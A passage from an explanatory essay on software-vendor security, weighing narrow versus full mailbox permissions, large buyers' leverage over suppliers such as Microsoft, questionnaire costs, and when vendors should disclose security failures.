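| Loss if thieves can read every mailbox | $5M | $50M |
| Yearly value with access to every mailbox | $138,000 − $50,000 = $88,000 | $138,000 − $500,000 = −$362,000 |
| Loss if thieves can read only calendars | $0.2M | $2M |
| Yearly value with the narrow version | $110,400 − $2,000 = $108,400 | $110,400 − $20,000 = $90,400 |

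If the vendor offers only full access, the law firm should follow Opet's advice and refuse the product. The ordinary company would lose money by refusing it, even with full access. Both do best with the narrow version. In practice, Opet's advice works better as a reason to refuse a permission than to refuse a product. The advice would also look stronger if the example counted the losses of clients and other outsiders whose messages are in those mailboxes.

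#### What a large bank can change

JPMorganChase has a better chance than almost any other company of making vendors offer the narrow version. A start-up would redesign its product to win the bank's business, but the bank can't easily leave the handful of providers that run its email or host its data. So it can reject small vendors it could do without more easily than the large ones whose failure would hurt it most.

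Large customers can still get large suppliers to change particular practices. After a Chinese hacking group read State Department email in 2023, CISA pressed Microsoft to stop reserving important logs for its more expensive licences. That July, Microsoft agreed to give customers on cheaper licences more of these logs at no extra charge. The change took an embarrassing theft and pressure from a government agency, but small businesses benefited without having to negotiate.

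Customers benefited because Microsoft changed the product for everyone. If JPMorganChase instead negotiates a private contract with its own logs and tokens that expire after an hour, the vendor's other customers may keep the permanent tokens. A bank that wants to improve the market should ask vendors to make the terms it negotiates the default for all customers.

A small customer has little power over a vendor, but it can decline optional permissions, wait a year for larger customers to find the problems, or share the work of checking with other customers. If a thorough review costs $15,000, reviewing 60 vendors would cost $900,000, which is far too much for a firm of 200 people. If 100 firms with the same vendors shared the reviews, each would pay $9,000.

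#### Responses to the letter

Khayat wrote that the letter had "hit a nerve" at the RSA Conference, a large security event that was opening when Opet published it. Commenters on LinkedIn were particularly annoyed at vendors that charge extra for logs and single sign-on. Khayat supported Opet's advice and told buyers to insist on better products, though his company stands to gain if they do. Online agreement among security staff also doesn't show that purchasing departments have changed what they buy.

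JPMorganChase's later steps, such as its guidance on AI agents and its limits on outside agents, changed only the bank's own advice and rules. They aren't evidence that any supplier has rebuilt a product because of the letter.

### The case against asking for more

Vendors have reasonable objections to disclosing evidence. A daily list of servers that failed their security test would help a thief, as would a record showing that the invoice agent can still send files without approval. One reason Anthropic gave for using evaluators is that some of the information needed to judge its safety work could help malicious actors. Trade secrets are another reason to withhold evidence, although Reuters' account of the October negotiations shows how easily that reason can be extended to facts about risk.

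The objection is much stronger for current weaknesses than for general design. One of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles was that a system's security shouldn't depend on keeping its design secret. A vendor can publish the fact that its tokens expire after an hour and work only from its own servers, since knowing this doesn't help a thief. It should be more careful with the names of the three servers that missed last night's test. It could give customers the coverage figure and show the details to an auditor or a large customer bound by a confidentiality agreement.

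Questionnaires cause a different problem, which is that they can take time away from security work. If each of the calendar assistant's 700 customers sends its own questionnaire every year and each takes six hours to answer, the vendor will spend 4,200 hours a year on them, more than two people's full-time work. In a company with five engineers, the people writing the answers are probably the ones who should be fixing the tokens. The budget office's complaint that compliance displaces security is fair in cases like this, even if the attestation form was a poor example.

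Buyers can make assessments less work by accepting one standard set of evidence, ideally in a shared format such as OSCAL, and asking extra questions only about their own risks. A buyer that has refused the vendor access to its mailboxes can also skip the questions about how the vendor protects mail.

Disclosure also puts honest vendors at a disadvantage. Anthropic disclosed that its filters had missed its contractors' traffic, and a buyer comparing it with a silent rival might conclude that the rival is safer. A regulator can correct this by requiring every vendor to report failures of the same kind, as the Cyber Resilience Act does for exploited flaws. A buyer can ask every vendor on its list the same question and treat a refusal to answer as worse than an embarrassing answer.

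Anthropic's timing was also sensible. It closed the gap in April and described it in August, when attackers could no longer use it. Customers should allow this kind of delay but limit it, because otherwise the vendor has no deadline for fixing the flaw. A contract could require private notice to affected customers within days, and a public account when the repair is complete or after 90 days, whichever comes first.
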